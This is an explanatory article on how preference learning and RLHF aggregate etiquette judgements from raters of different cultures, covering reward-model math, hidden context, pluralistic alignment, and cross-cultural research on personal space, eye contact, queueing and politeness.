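# Aggregating conflicting etiquette norms from raters of different cultures

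## How a model learns manners from raters who disagree

Etiquette is the set of norms for polite conduct, such as how close to stand, who goes first in a queue, how long to hold someone's gaze, and how bluntly to refuse. It now applies to AI systems too, since chatbots decline requests and deliver bad news, and robots and animated assistants meet people face to face. Developers write down some of these systems' manners as rules. Much of the rest comes from raters, who score a system's possible behaviours or say which of two is better. Raters come from many countries and disagree, partly along cultural lines, but the developer has one system to train.

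The technique that turns raters' judgements into behaviour uses preference learning, which fits a model to people's comparisons or ratings so that it predicts what they prefer. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. Most of the research is on text, but the method works for any behaviour that people can compare, including where a robot looks.

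### From comparisons to behaviour

After its first training, a language model can only continue a text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps that turn it into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example answers until it follows instructions. They then collect comparisons from raters and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores each response or action. Finally, the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

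Much of what this changes is the model's manner. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply briskly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Another first acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then gives much the same advice. The raters choose between these replies, and the choice is a matter of etiquette.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes how contractors scored each of several outputs for a prompt from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as denigrating a protected class, and then ranked the whole set. For the reward model, they ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. In its written instructions for the final evaluations, OpenAI asked for "kindness, respect and consideration" towards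 other people. In borderline cases, raters were to pick the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Neither instruction specifies whose idea of respect applies, so each rater had to use their own.

To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model: the chance of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference of their scores. If r(i) and r(j) are the scores of options i and j, then

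P(i preferred to j) = exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))) = σ(r(i) − r(j)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the leader about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score means something only in relation to other scores.

Training fits the reward model by lowering its average penalty over all comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen reply 2 points above the rejected one and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been changed to output a single number.

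The last step trains the assistant to raise its expected score, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. A coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three quarters of comparisons favour the warm reply over the brisk one. The best-fitting gap in score is then ln 3, about 1.1. The exact solution of the training problem multiplies the assistant's starting odds between the two replies by exp(gap/β). If the assistant started at even odds, it would reproduce the raters' three-to-one split at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the odds would be 59,049 to one. The InstructGPT team used 0.02. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution, but they shift the odds in the same direction, so a majority preference among raters can become nearly a fixed habit in the assistant. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels, cites a related finding that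 training on aggregated labels rewards a model equally for a decisive choice whether or not the raters agreed.

It therefore matters who the raters are. Nineteen of the InstructGPT contractors answered a survey; 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. OpenAI had screened candidates partly on how often their rankings and their flagging of sensitive speech matched its researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. This screening removed some disagreement before training began. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five organisations and found little on how developers select and train raters, or on how raters' backgrounds might shape the data. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, major developers virtually stopped reporting such information after 2022.

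The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, treats preference tuning as the stage that makes a model socially acceptable, and notes that developers increasingly use a stronger model instead of human raters to supply the comparisons. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the mix of human and AI comparisons for the newest models, though Lambert reports that leading developers still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Using an AI rater does not remove the cultural question, since its own sense of politeness comes from its training.

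Raters can also choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave everyday prompts to 21 language models and classified the values in the answers. In 60 to 80% of cases, none of four sampled answers leaned towards traditional values, or none put security before self-expression. When such an answer is missing, the data don't record that a rater would have preferred it.

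### What counts as an etiquette norm

An etiquette norm is a social norm, specifically a shared expectation about polite or appropriate conduct in a given kind of situation. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for various members in different situations. Its first examples include how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. By this definition, whether a steady gaze is polite depends on the group, the people involved and the occasion.

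A norm is also different from a habit. The encyclopedia's entry *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they hold two sorts of belief. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what others will do, and normative expectations are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is common, but it is not a social norm, because people do it whether or not they expect others to. A norm, such as sharing food, can also affect behaviour when hardly anyone is seen to follow it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik people hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share.

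Personal opinion is a third thing, and it can differ from both. In one study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Asking only for their own views would have produced a unanimous answer but missed what they all believed the custom to be.

A rater who marks steady eye contact as "better" in a comparison task may be describing how people around them behave, reporting what their neighbours would approve of, or stating a private taste, and the task usually doesn't show which. Lambert lists a version of this problem among the field's open questions, asking whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. For etiquette, the natural target is the normative expectation, meaning what raters think others would approve of, because politeness depends on what other people will take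 as polite. Asking raters only which of two options is better does not reliably elicit that expectation.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the general problem "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not given to the reward model. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from well-off families and prefer other content. The reward model has no data on users' incomes, so it learns that information about the grant is unhelpful, and the chatbot stops offering it to the students who need it.

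In the paper's notation, a rater's valuation is u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context, such as the criterion the rater was applying, the day of the week, momentary error, or the rater's identity. The reward model takes only a as input. For two options a and b, the data reveal only the probability that a wins, averaged over all the values of z among the raters.

A rater's culture shapes their judgement, but the usual record of a comparison (a prompt, two options and a choice) omits it. Suppose raters choose a warm reply over a brisk one three times in four. Every rater might waver and pick the warm reply 75% of the time, or three quarters of raters might always pick it while the rest never do, because sympathy from a stranger is considered intrusive where they live. The fitted gap between the replies' scores is ln 3 in both cases. But in the first case the warm reply suits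 everyone fairly well, while in the second it reliably puts off one person in four. Recording who chose what would distinguish the two cases, but collecting more anonymous comparisons of the same pair would not.

A reward model fitted to comparisons from raters who disagree still ranks the options. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks them by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each option wins.

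Recording a rater's country helps, but only partly. In their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn against using country or language as a stand-in for culture. The human half of the study by Zhang and colleagues supports this warning. They offered 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India a choice of chatbot replies that expressed different values, and preferences varied widely within each country. The situation a rater has in mind can also be hidden. Two raters with the same norms may disagree about eye contact because one pictures a job interview and the other a funeral.

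### The gaze example

Every comparison of the methods uses the same invented example, with the same numbers. A reception robot has to choose where to look while a visitor speaks to it. Of the people who rate its behaviour, 60% come from culture A and 40% from culture B. The table shows how much raters from each culture value each option.

| Option | Culture A (60% of raters) | Culture B (40% of raters) |
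|---|---|---|
| Steady gaze | 1.0 | 0 |
| Brief glances | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Averted gaze | 0 | 1.0 |

Cultures A and B are hypothetical. For simplicity, the example ignores differences among people of the same culture and treats a value of 1.0 in A as worth the same as a value of 1.0 in B, which no comparison data could establish.

### Three kinds of pluralism and three policies

Researchers call the goal of making AI systems serve people with conflicting values "pluralistic alignment". *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of the term.

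Overton pluralism, named after the range of ideas the public finds acceptable (the Overton window), means answering a question with the whole set of reasonable answers. A chatbot could do this for a traveller who asks how much eye contact to make abroad, by describing several customs and saying where each holds. The reception robot cannot, because it has to choose how much eye contact to make. Sorensen and colleagues note that the approach needs answers long enough to cover more than one view, and that a badly chosen range of answers produces false balance.

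A model is steerably pluralistic if it faithfully reflects a particular attribute or perspective when told to. For example, the robot would avert its gaze if told to reflect "culture B". Someone must first decide which attributes the model may follow, and a broad attribute makes stereotyping more likely.

Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If the raters are that population and each chooses their favourite option, the robot would look steadily at six visitors in ten and away from the other four, regardless of who they were. Matching a distribution makes sense for simulating a survey, but the authors caution that this randomness is undesirable where a system's behaviour needs tight control.

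Wu and Bodhwani add that none of these goals is well defined until one specifies whose preferences count, and they warn that a model can match the overall average while being wrong about each group. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size prefer some option. A model that estimates 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall figure of 50% exactly. Similarly, a system could match the world's etiquette norms on average while applying the wrong culture's norms to each culture.

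Besides these goals for the model's behaviour, whoever trains the robot needs a policy for the ratings, and there are three candidates. With averaging, developers train one reward model on all raters' judgements without identifying the raters, and the robot behaves the same way everywhere. With conditioning, they give the reward model the culture, place or situation as an input, so its score for a steady gaze can change with the visitor or setting. With local deference, the robot follows the etiquette of the place or group where it acts, whatever other raters prefer.

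A conditioned reward model and local deference can both lead a robot to avert its gaze in a city where culture B prevails. But the conditioned model may still take into account what raters from culture A think a robot should do there, if the data include their opinions. Local deference ignores those opinions.

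## How far cultures differ on personal space, eye contact, queues and politeness

Real cultures differ less neatly than cultures A and B in the gaze example, which want opposite things from the robot and have no internal disagreement. Researchers have also measured some differences much more than others. There are figures on personal space from 42 countries, but most experiments on eye contact compare Japan with one Western country, and hardly anyone has compared queues. Some studies record what people do, while others record what people find comfortable or consider appropriate, and the results don't always match.

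### Personal space

In the 1960s, the American anthropologist Edward Hall founded the study of personal space, which he called proxemics. He divided the space around a person into four zones, which *Interpersonal Distance in the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis* gives in metric units: an intimate zone for partners and family (up to 45 cm), a personal zone for close friends (45 to 120 cm), a social zone for strangers (120 to 365 cm) and a public zone beyond that. Hall based these figures only on observational case studies. Later experiments confirmed that personal space is roughly circular but consistently found a smaller radius, about a metre.

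Hall thought culture mattered more than anything else in setting these distances, so a distance one culture reserves for intimates might be ordinary between acquaintances in another. In his classification, people stand closer and touch more in "contact" cultures, which he located in southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab world, than in "non-contact" cultures, which he located in North America, northern Europe and Asia.

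Early studies mostly supported him. *National Preferred Interpersonal Distance Curbs the Spread of COVID-19* (Gokmen, Turen and colleagues, 2020) summarises several, including one in which Greeks and Italians had a narrower sense of personal space than Swedes, Scots and Americans. But many of the early researchers compared foreign students in the United States with American ones, and people who choose to study abroad may not be typical of their countries. Results for Asian countries were mixed, and nobody had studied African ones.

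Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues ran the largest study of personal space so far, *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (2017). In 2013 they gave the same paper questionnaire to 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries, including Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda. They recruited through advertisements, personal contacts and shopping centres rather than relying on students. The questionnaire showed two human figures, A and B, at either end of a scale from 0 to 220 cm. Participants imagined being A and marked how close B could come before conversation became uncomfortable. They did this for a stranger, an acquaintance and a close person. The drawing needed almost no translation.

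The paper's overall figures of 135 cm for strangers, 92 cm for acquaintances and 32 cm for close people match the intercepts in its regression table. An intercept is what a model predicts when every other variable equals zero, and these figures can't be averages of the answers, as the paper calls them. Jarrett (2017), in *You're in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world*, read approximate country values off the paper's chart. The lowest value for close people is about 40 cm, which is higher than the paper's average of 32. The values for strangers run from about 80 to about 140 cm, with England near the middle at about a metre. *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* reports the Croatian averages from the same data as 109, 90 and 76 cm. About a metre is a sensible starting point for a designer who wants one rough figure for strangers.

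Romanians, Hungarians and Saudis wanted the most distance from strangers, and Argentinians, Peruvians and Bulgarians wanted the least. Hall's division into contact and noncontact cultures fits these results badly. Argentina and Peru are where he would expect them, but Saudis, whose culture he would also call a contact culture, wanted some of the largest distances. Romania and Bulgaria are neighbors but are at opposite ends of the ranking, although Romania's result is based on only 56 people, 48 of them women.

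How countries rank on personal distance depends on the relationship. Countries where people keep strangers farther away tend to do the same with acquaintances (a correlation of 0.69), but the correlation between distance from strangers and distance from close people is only 0.38. Romanians, who kept strangers farthest away, let close people come to about 50 cm. Norwegians were in the middle for strangers but kept the smallest distance from close people. Quartz's *Researchers quantified how close is too close to get to another person* notes that Saudis stand farther from their intimates than Argentinians do from strangers. A single "closeness" setting per country would therefore be wrong for many relationships.

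Sorokowska and colleagues found that temperature was the only national characteristic with a clear effect on these distances. For each extra degree Celsius in average annual temperature, people let strangers come 0.8 cm closer but kept people they were close to 1.3 cm farther away. The researchers suggest that warmth may make people feel socially closer, and that people in cold places may gain something from huddling, but they can't test either idea with their data. National development, favouritism towards one's own group, disease levels and population growth did not reliably predict distance.

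Age and gender had small effects. Women kept strangers 3.7 cm farther away than men did, and acquaintances 2.7 cm farther. This gender gap was concentrated in certain countries, including Switzerland, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. Most earlier studies had found that women prefer to be closer. The discrepancy may be partly because the questionnaire didn't specify whether the approaching person was a man or a woman. Older people kept acquaintances and intimates farther away, by about 3 cm for every 40 years of age.

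Individuals within a country differ much more than that. The standard deviation of the Croatian answers about strangers was 29 cm. If those answers roughly follow a bell curve, about two thirds of Croatians fall within a band 57 cm wide, nearly as wide as the gap between the average Romanian and the average Argentinian. Much of the uncertainty about where a robot should stop therefore remains even when the visitor is known to be Croatian.

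The drawing task has other weaknesses, several of which the researchers point out. It records what people think they would prefer, but they might stand elsewhere in a real conversation. The words "close person" may have nudged people towards a short distance, and marking all three distances on one sheet may have made the answers depend on each other. The task also measures the participant's own comfort, which is closer to a private taste than to a normative expectation.

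### Eye contact

Some evidence supports the usual account that Westerners take eye contact as a sign of attention and interest, while East Asians lower their gaze out of respect. In a 1986 survey by the psychologist Michael Argyle and colleagues, people in Britain and Italy put more weight on looking a conversation partner in the eye than people in Japan and Hong Kong did. Observers of business negotiations found that Japanese managers made less eye contact than American ones. Japanese people also looked at their questioner less than Canadians did while working out answers to hard questions.

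Cultures may differ on eye contact because it affects people's bodies differently depending on where they grew up, or because it affects them similarly but means something different. Akechi, Senju and colleagues (2013), in *Attention to Eye Contact in the West and East*, tried to distinguish these explanations with 20 Finnish and 20 Japanese students. Each student sat about a metre from a woman of their own nationality, behind a liquid-crystal window that switched from opaque to clear for five seconds at a time. The woman kept a neutral face and either looked straight at the student, looked 30 degrees to one side or kept her eyes closed.

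The team measured heart rate, which briefly slows when something catches a person's attention. It slowed more for a direct gaze than for an averted one, by a similar amount in both groups. When the students could open and close the window themselves, both groups spent less time looking at a face with a direct gaze, an average of 5.8 seconds compared with 6.7 for an averted gaze. Both groups also said they felt more aroused by a direct gaze. One physical difference was that the Finnish students' hearts sped up when they controlled the window and the Japanese students' hearts did not, but this happened whichever way the woman was looking.

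The two groups of students differed more in how they judged the face. To allow for the different models, the researchers subtracted each student's rating of the same woman with her eyes closed. On a seven-point scale, a direct gaze then raised the Japanese students' ratings of her anger by 1.35 points and the Finns' by 0.40. It lowered the Japanese students' ratings of her approachability by 1.85 points and raised the Finns' by 0.60. The Japanese students also tended to find the directly gazing face less pleasant, but that difference was too small to rule out chance.

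These results suggest that two raters can react equally strongly when a robot looks at them and still give it opposite ratings. But the evidence is slight. Only 40 students took part, each rated each gaze direction once, and they saw a silent, blank-faced stranger appear behind a window, which is not much like meeting a receptionist.

In *Eye Contact Perception in the West and East*, Uono and Hietanen (2015) report results that fit the usual account less well. They first tested whether 30 Finnish and 30 Japanese students disagreed about what counts as being looked at. Each student saw photographs of 16 faces, half Finnish and half Japanese, with the eyes turned by up to 10 degrees to either side. Each face appeared for 150 milliseconds, and the student then chose between "looking at me" and "not looking at me". Overall, the two groups chose "looking at me" about equally often. The Finns chose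 it somewhat more often for Japanese faces than for Finnish ones, while the Japanese students treated both alike.

When the students rated how pleasant it felt to look at each face, a direct gaze scored higher than an averted one across the two groups together. The Japanese students' averages show the larger preference. On a nine-point scale, they gave Japanese faces 4.64 with a direct gaze and 4.24 with an averted one, while the Finns gave the same faces 4.83 and 4.69. These results seem to conflict with Akechi's, but Uono and Hietanen asked how the student felt, while the strongest differences in the earlier study concerned what the other person seemed to be like. In that study, too, the students' own feelings of pleasantness didn't differ by culture. A live person may also have a stronger effect than a photograph. Anyone who collects ratings of a robot's gaze will face the same choice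 of question, and "Was this pleasant?" might produce less cultural disagreement than "Did it seem angry?"

Neither experiment involved a conversation. In *Culture modulates face scanning during dyadic social interactions*, Haensel, Danvers and colleagues (2020) put eye-tracking glasses on 29 British or Irish people in London and 27 Japanese people in Kyoto. Each participant talked with a local research assistant sitting about a metre away. The two introduced themselves, played a guessing game and told each other a story from a year printed on a coin.

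The glasses did not show Japanese participants avoiding the assistant's eyes. The Japanese group and the British and Irish group did not differ significantly in how much time they spent looking at the assistant's face, and both looked much more while listening than while speaking. During introductions, for instance, the typical Japanese participant looked at the face for 84% of the listening time and 44% of the speaking time, compared with 91% and 64% for the British and Irish group. The groups did differ in where on the face they looked. While listening to an introduction, the typical Japanese participant spent 85% of their face-looking time on the upper half, which includes the eyes, compared with 53% for the British and Irish participants, who looked more at the mouth.

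The usual account could still be right. A finer analysis showed that Japanese participants looked between the eyes, which might let them face someone while avoiding full eye contact. English speakers may also get more from watching the mouth, because English consonants are easier to lip-read than Japanese ones. Each country had only one assistant, and the British one had a beard, which could have drawn attention to his mouth. However, many of the same participants also showed cultural differences when they looked at other faces on a screen.

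The glasses recorded only one side of each conversation, so they could not show how often both people looked at each other at the same time. A follow-up by Haensel, Smith and Senju, *Cultural differences in mutual gaze during face-to-face interactions*, tracked both people in 20 East Asian and 20 Western pairs of strangers. The researchers expected less mutual gaze in the East Asian pairs but found significantly more. In the storytelling task, the East Asian pairs' spells of mutual gaze also lasted longer.

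In this study, "mutual gaze" meant that both people were looking at each other's faces, because the equipment was not precise enough to isolate the eyes. The East Asian participants were Chinese and Japanese people who had moved to London an average of five months earlier, so they may not be typical of people living in China and Japan. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that East Asians look away.

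Differences in situation may explain much of the conflict. The older findings came largely from negotiations, doctors' appointments and difficult questions, while the eye-tracking studies used friendly chats between people with no obvious difference in rank. If lowering one's gaze is a sign of respect, it should be most common towards a superior, but none of these four studies varied rank. People can also value eye contact less and practise it just as much, since surveys measure people's views of the rules and eye-tracking glasses measure where they look. Whichever explanation is right, a developer shouldn't replace "culture B" in the gaze example with "Japan" and program the robot to look away.

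### Queues

There is little evidence on how queueing differs between cultures, though travellers have plenty of stories about it. The best-known experiment, reported in *Response to Intrusion into Waiting Lines* (Milgram, Liberty and colleagues, 1986), took place only in New York. Students pushed into 129 real queues at places such as railway ticket counters and betting shops. The intruder stepped in between the third and fourth person, said in a neutral voice that they would like to get in there, and faced forward.

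Someone objected in about half of the queues when there was one intruder, and in about nine out of ten when there were two. Most objections came from people behind the intruder, who had lost a place. But objections became much rarer when the researchers placed silent accomplices directly behind the intruder. The people farther back had lost just as much time, so lost time can't be the whole explanation. Queuers seem to expect the person directly behind the intruder to object, and to take that person's silence as permission.

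Nobody complained in half of the New York queues with a lone intruder, but people can disapprove of queue-jumping and still leave it to someone else to object. A model trained on recordings of queues would therefore learn what people put up with, and ratings might give a better idea of what they approve of.

Comparisons between countries mostly concern how closely people stand in line. Gokmen and colleagues cite a report that Americans keep their personal space even in crowded queues, while people in similar Chinese queues may stand close enough to touch. If that is right, a robot that leaves a one-metre gap could seem considerate in the United States but seem not to be in the queue in China. The report covers only these two countries, and it does not address whether people there hold different views on saving places, letting someone with one item go first, or giving priority to the elderly.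 Until someone collects ratings on those questions in many countries, developers will have little more than anecdotes to rely on.

### Politeness and directness

Linguists have argued for decades over whether one theory of politeness can cover every culture. The most influential attempt is Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* (1987), which draws mainly on English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. It starts from "face", the public self-image that everyone wants to keep. Negative face is the wish to be left free to act, which a request threatens. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, which criticism threatens.

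How much care a speaker should take depends on how serious the threat is. Brown and Levinson write this as a sum:

W = D + P + R,

where D is the social distance between the two people, P is the power the listener has over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the act counts as in that culture. Asking a friend to pass the salt scores low on all three. Asking a professor one has never met to extend a deadline scores high on all three. As W rises, speakers move from saying the thing bluntly, to softening it with friendliness (positive politeness), to softening it with deference and apology (negative politeness), to hinting, and finally to saying nothing at all.

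In this theory, politeness works by the same mechanism everywhere, but cultures can disagree about how distant two strangers are, how much rank counts and which favours are large. They can also prefer one kind of softening over another. The warm reply to the panicking user, for instance, is positive politeness, which not every culture welcomes from a stranger.

East Asian linguists disputed the claim that Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness is universal. Yoshiko Matsumoto argued in *Reexamination of the Universality of Face* (1988) that Japanese speakers care less about protecting their freedom of action than about showing that they know their place in a relationship. One of her examples is *yoroshiku onegaishimasu*, a phrase people say when introduced, which literally asks the other person to treat them well. Under Brown and Levinson's theory, this request imposes on a stranger and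 should be slightly rude, but in Japan it is polite because it acknowledges that the speaker depends on the listener.

Matsumoto also pointed out that Japanese has no neutral way to say even "today is Saturday". The speaker has to choose a verb ending that shows how they stand towards the listener, although the sentence threatens nobody. Sachiko Ide (1989), in *Formal Forms and Discernment*, called this side of politeness "discernment" (*wakimae* in Japanese). A speaker observes who is present and uses the form the situation requires, whereas Brown and Levinson's speaker chooses a strategy to achieve something. Yueguo Gu (1990), in *Politeness Phenomena in Modern Chinese*, pointed out that a Chinese host who presses a guest again and again to stay for dinner is being polite, even though Brown and Levinson's theory would count each repetition as a further intrusion.

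Defenders replied that the formula can account for much of this. Atsushi Fukada and Noriko Asato argued in 2004 that when the listener's rank is high enough, P and D make W large even if R is close to zero, so the theory does predict honorifics in a remark about the day of the week. This argument works less well for the repeated invitation, where a larger imposition is the more polite choice. And the more freely each culture may set the three values, the less the formula predicts before someone has asked people in that culture. Both camps agree that politeness depends on who is speaking to whom, so in preference learning, a comparison task that leaves out the relationship adds to the hidden context.

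*Cross-Cultural Pragmatics* (Blum-Kulka, House and Kasper, 1989) reports a project that compared how directly speakers of five languages make requests. Participants filled in the missing line of written dialogues, such as a student asking a flatmate to clean the kitchen. Argentinian Spanish speakers made direct requests most often, followed by Hebrew speakers, and Australian English speakers made them least often. But all five groups relied most on conventional indirect forms such as "could you", so they differed in how often they departed from a shared default. Written answers to imagined situations have the same weakness as the drawing task, since people may phrase things differently aloud.

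Persian *taarof*, a system of ritual offers and refusals, is a harder case because it can reverse the literal meaning of what people say. A taxi driver may wave away the fare, and the passenger is expected to insist on paying, often several times. A guest turns down food they want, and the host keeps offering it. Taking the first offer or refusal literally is rude.

Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, wrote 450 role-play scenarios to test whether language models understand taarof, and gave some of them to 33 people for comparison. Where taarof was called for, native Persian speakers responded appropriately about 82% of the time. People of Iranian descent who had grown up with the language at home but gone to school mainly in English did so 60% of the time, and people with no Iranian background 42%, about the same as the language models of the time. With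 only 11 people in each group, the percentages are rough, but the groups rank in the order one would expect.

The result for non-Iranians shows a risk in pooling raters. These participants didn't know the custom, rather than having a rival preference about taxi fares. To them, a passenger who thanks the driver and keeps the money looks gracious. If most raters come from outside Iran, their majority vote could teach a system to be rude in Persian. Even native speakers missed the expected response about one time in five, so the custom isn't perfectly clear to them either.

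### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Studies of one kind of behaviour can make cultures look very different, because researchers tend to study behaviours on which they expect cultures to differ. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader range. Its Global Study of Everyday Norms combined 15 behaviours, such as talking, eating, crying, kissing and using a mobile phone, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a library, a bus and a job interview, to make 150 scenarios. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated random subsets of these scenarios on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate". The main analysis covers the 17,288 people in 71 societies whose data arrived by a preset deadline.

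Societies largely agreed on which scenarios are worse than others. Kissing in a job interview was rated among the least appropriate nearly everywhere, and the researchers conclude that norms vary far more between situations than between societies. Someone who moves abroad will usually find that a familiar behaviour is as acceptable on the bus there as it was at home.

People also agreed on what is wrong with a given behaviour. Some participants chose whether a critic would mainly object to it as vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking sense. The team split the societies into a more and a less individualistic half and compared their answers across the 150 scenarios, finding correlations of 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense. Both halves saw laughing out loud in a library as inconsiderate, for example. Whether a behaviour was seen as vulgar depended almost entirely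 on the behaviour itself, while whether it was seen as inconsiderate or senseless depended mostly on where it took place.

Societies differ in how much weight they give to these objections. To explain the pattern, the researchers measured what they call individualistic morality, using dilemmas in which participants had to choose, for instance, between causing someone pain and being disloyal to their family. Society scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. Each additional point went with appropriateness ratings 0.28 higher on average, so the model predicts a gap of about 0.9 between Ethiopia and Sweden, on a scale where the lowest and highest possible ratings are five points apart. More individualistic societies were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but less so when a behaviour was inconsiderate or looked odd in its setting.

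Much of the overall gap would disappear if raters compared behaviours instead of scoring them. If Swedes rated everything 0.9 points higher than Ethiopians, the two groups would still make the same choices. The difference in how they weigh crudeness against inconvenience would remain. If one option is a little crude but bothers nobody and the other is proper but holds everyone up, a Swede is more likely to choose the first and an Ethiopian the second. A developer who collects comparisons can expect cultural disagreement to be concentrated in pairs like that.

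People's own explanations are an unreliable guide to those weights. The researchers asked participants how relevant each concern was to their judgements, then compared the answers with how strongly each concern predicted a society's ratings. Across societies, the correlation between the two was 0.84 for inconsiderateness, but only 0.37 for vulgarity and 0.25 for lacking sense. Developers who based a system's manners on what people say they care about would get consideration roughly right but misjudge how much vulgarity matters in different places.

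The broad agreement does not prove that etiquette is nearly universal. The list ranges from talking in a park to kissing in a job interview, and almost any societies would produce similar rankings with contrasts that large. Finer choices, such as how long to hold a gaze, leave more room to disagree, and none of the 15 behaviours concerns distance, queuing or eye contact. The Saudi survey left out kissing and the Kuwaiti one left out kissing and flirting, so some of the most sensitive items are missing where they might have shown the greatest difference. The samples were also unrepresentative, with an average age of 27 and a majority of students, although their values tracked those in representative national surveys fairly closely. Young, educated people in different countries may resemble each other more than older people in those countries do.

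The study also shows that norms change over time. A team led by the psychologist Michele Gelfand had asked about 12 of the behaviours in the same 10 situations between 2000 and 2003, and Eriksson and colleagues compared the answers from 22 societies that took part both times.

| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where it became more acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
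| Listening to headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 91% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59% |
| Bargaining | 0.00 | 41% |
| Singing | 0.00 | 41% |
| Talking | −0.02 | 45% |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 36% |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 41% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

Most of the changes are small, and behavior that was inappropriate 20 years ago generally still is. But the societies moved in similar directions. Crying became more acceptable in all 22, and arguing became less acceptable in nearly all.

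The researchers had predicted that people would become more relaxed in general and stricter about inconsiderate behaviour, and both happened, although the general relaxation was slight. They had also predicted more tolerance of vulgarity, but found less. They suggest that people may now see vulgar behaviour in public as a way of offending others, and so judge it as inconsiderate. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result. With only two surveys, they can't tell whether attitudes shifted gradually or all at once, and the COVID-19 pandemic fell between the two.

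## Collecting ratings and finding out what kind of disagreement they contain

Published surveys cover few of the choices a reception robot has to make, so its developer will probably have to collect new ratings. The raters will disagree, and the right fix depends on why. Better checks help if raters answer carelessly, and a clearer question helps if they misunderstand it. Training the reward model to take culture into account helps only if cultures really differ. The developer can find out which of these applies only by planning for it before rating starts.

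### Whom to ask and what to record

The most important data to keep are each rater's own answers, with a code that links all the answers from one person. Developers often discard these data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of comparisons between chatbot replies. Their public versions had contained only combined judgements, and HelpSteer2's also left out the examples on which raters disagreed most. The team could study the disagreement only because the datasets' creators helped them release the individual answers.

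Because a country is a crude label for a culture, the form should also record where the rater grew up, where they live now and for how long, and which languages they used at home and at school. A form that recorded only home language would have combined the two Persian-speaking groups in the taarof study, although one did much better than the other.

Raters' age and gender matter partly because samples differ between countries. If the raters from one country are students and those from another are retired, a difference between generations will look like a difference between cultures. Eriksson and colleagues also asked about education, social status and whether participants came from the city or the countryside. With these details, a developer can compare similar people across countries, or weight each country's raters to match its population.

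Careless answers can also look like cultural differences. Eriksson's survey included an item telling participants to tick two particular boxes to show that they were reading. Only 15,599 of the 25,422 participants passed the study's attention checks, and the pass rate varied widely between societies. Random answers pull an average towards the middle of the scale. Suppose attentive raters in two countries give a behaviour 1.5 out of 6, but 30% of raters in one country answer at random. That country's average will be 2.1, and it will seem more permissive. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis with only the people who had passed.

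### Describing the scene

Raters asked "Is a steady gaze polite?" have to imagine who is looking at whom, and why. A usable question about the reception robot would specify the kind of building, the visitor's reason for coming, their rough age, their distance from the robot and how many seconds the gaze lasts.

Every added detail multiplies the number of scenarios. Adding three ranks and two genders to Eriksson's 150 scenarios would make 900, too many for one person to rate, so each rater should get a random subset, as in that survey. Without random assignment, raters from one country might happen to see more of the awkward scenarios.

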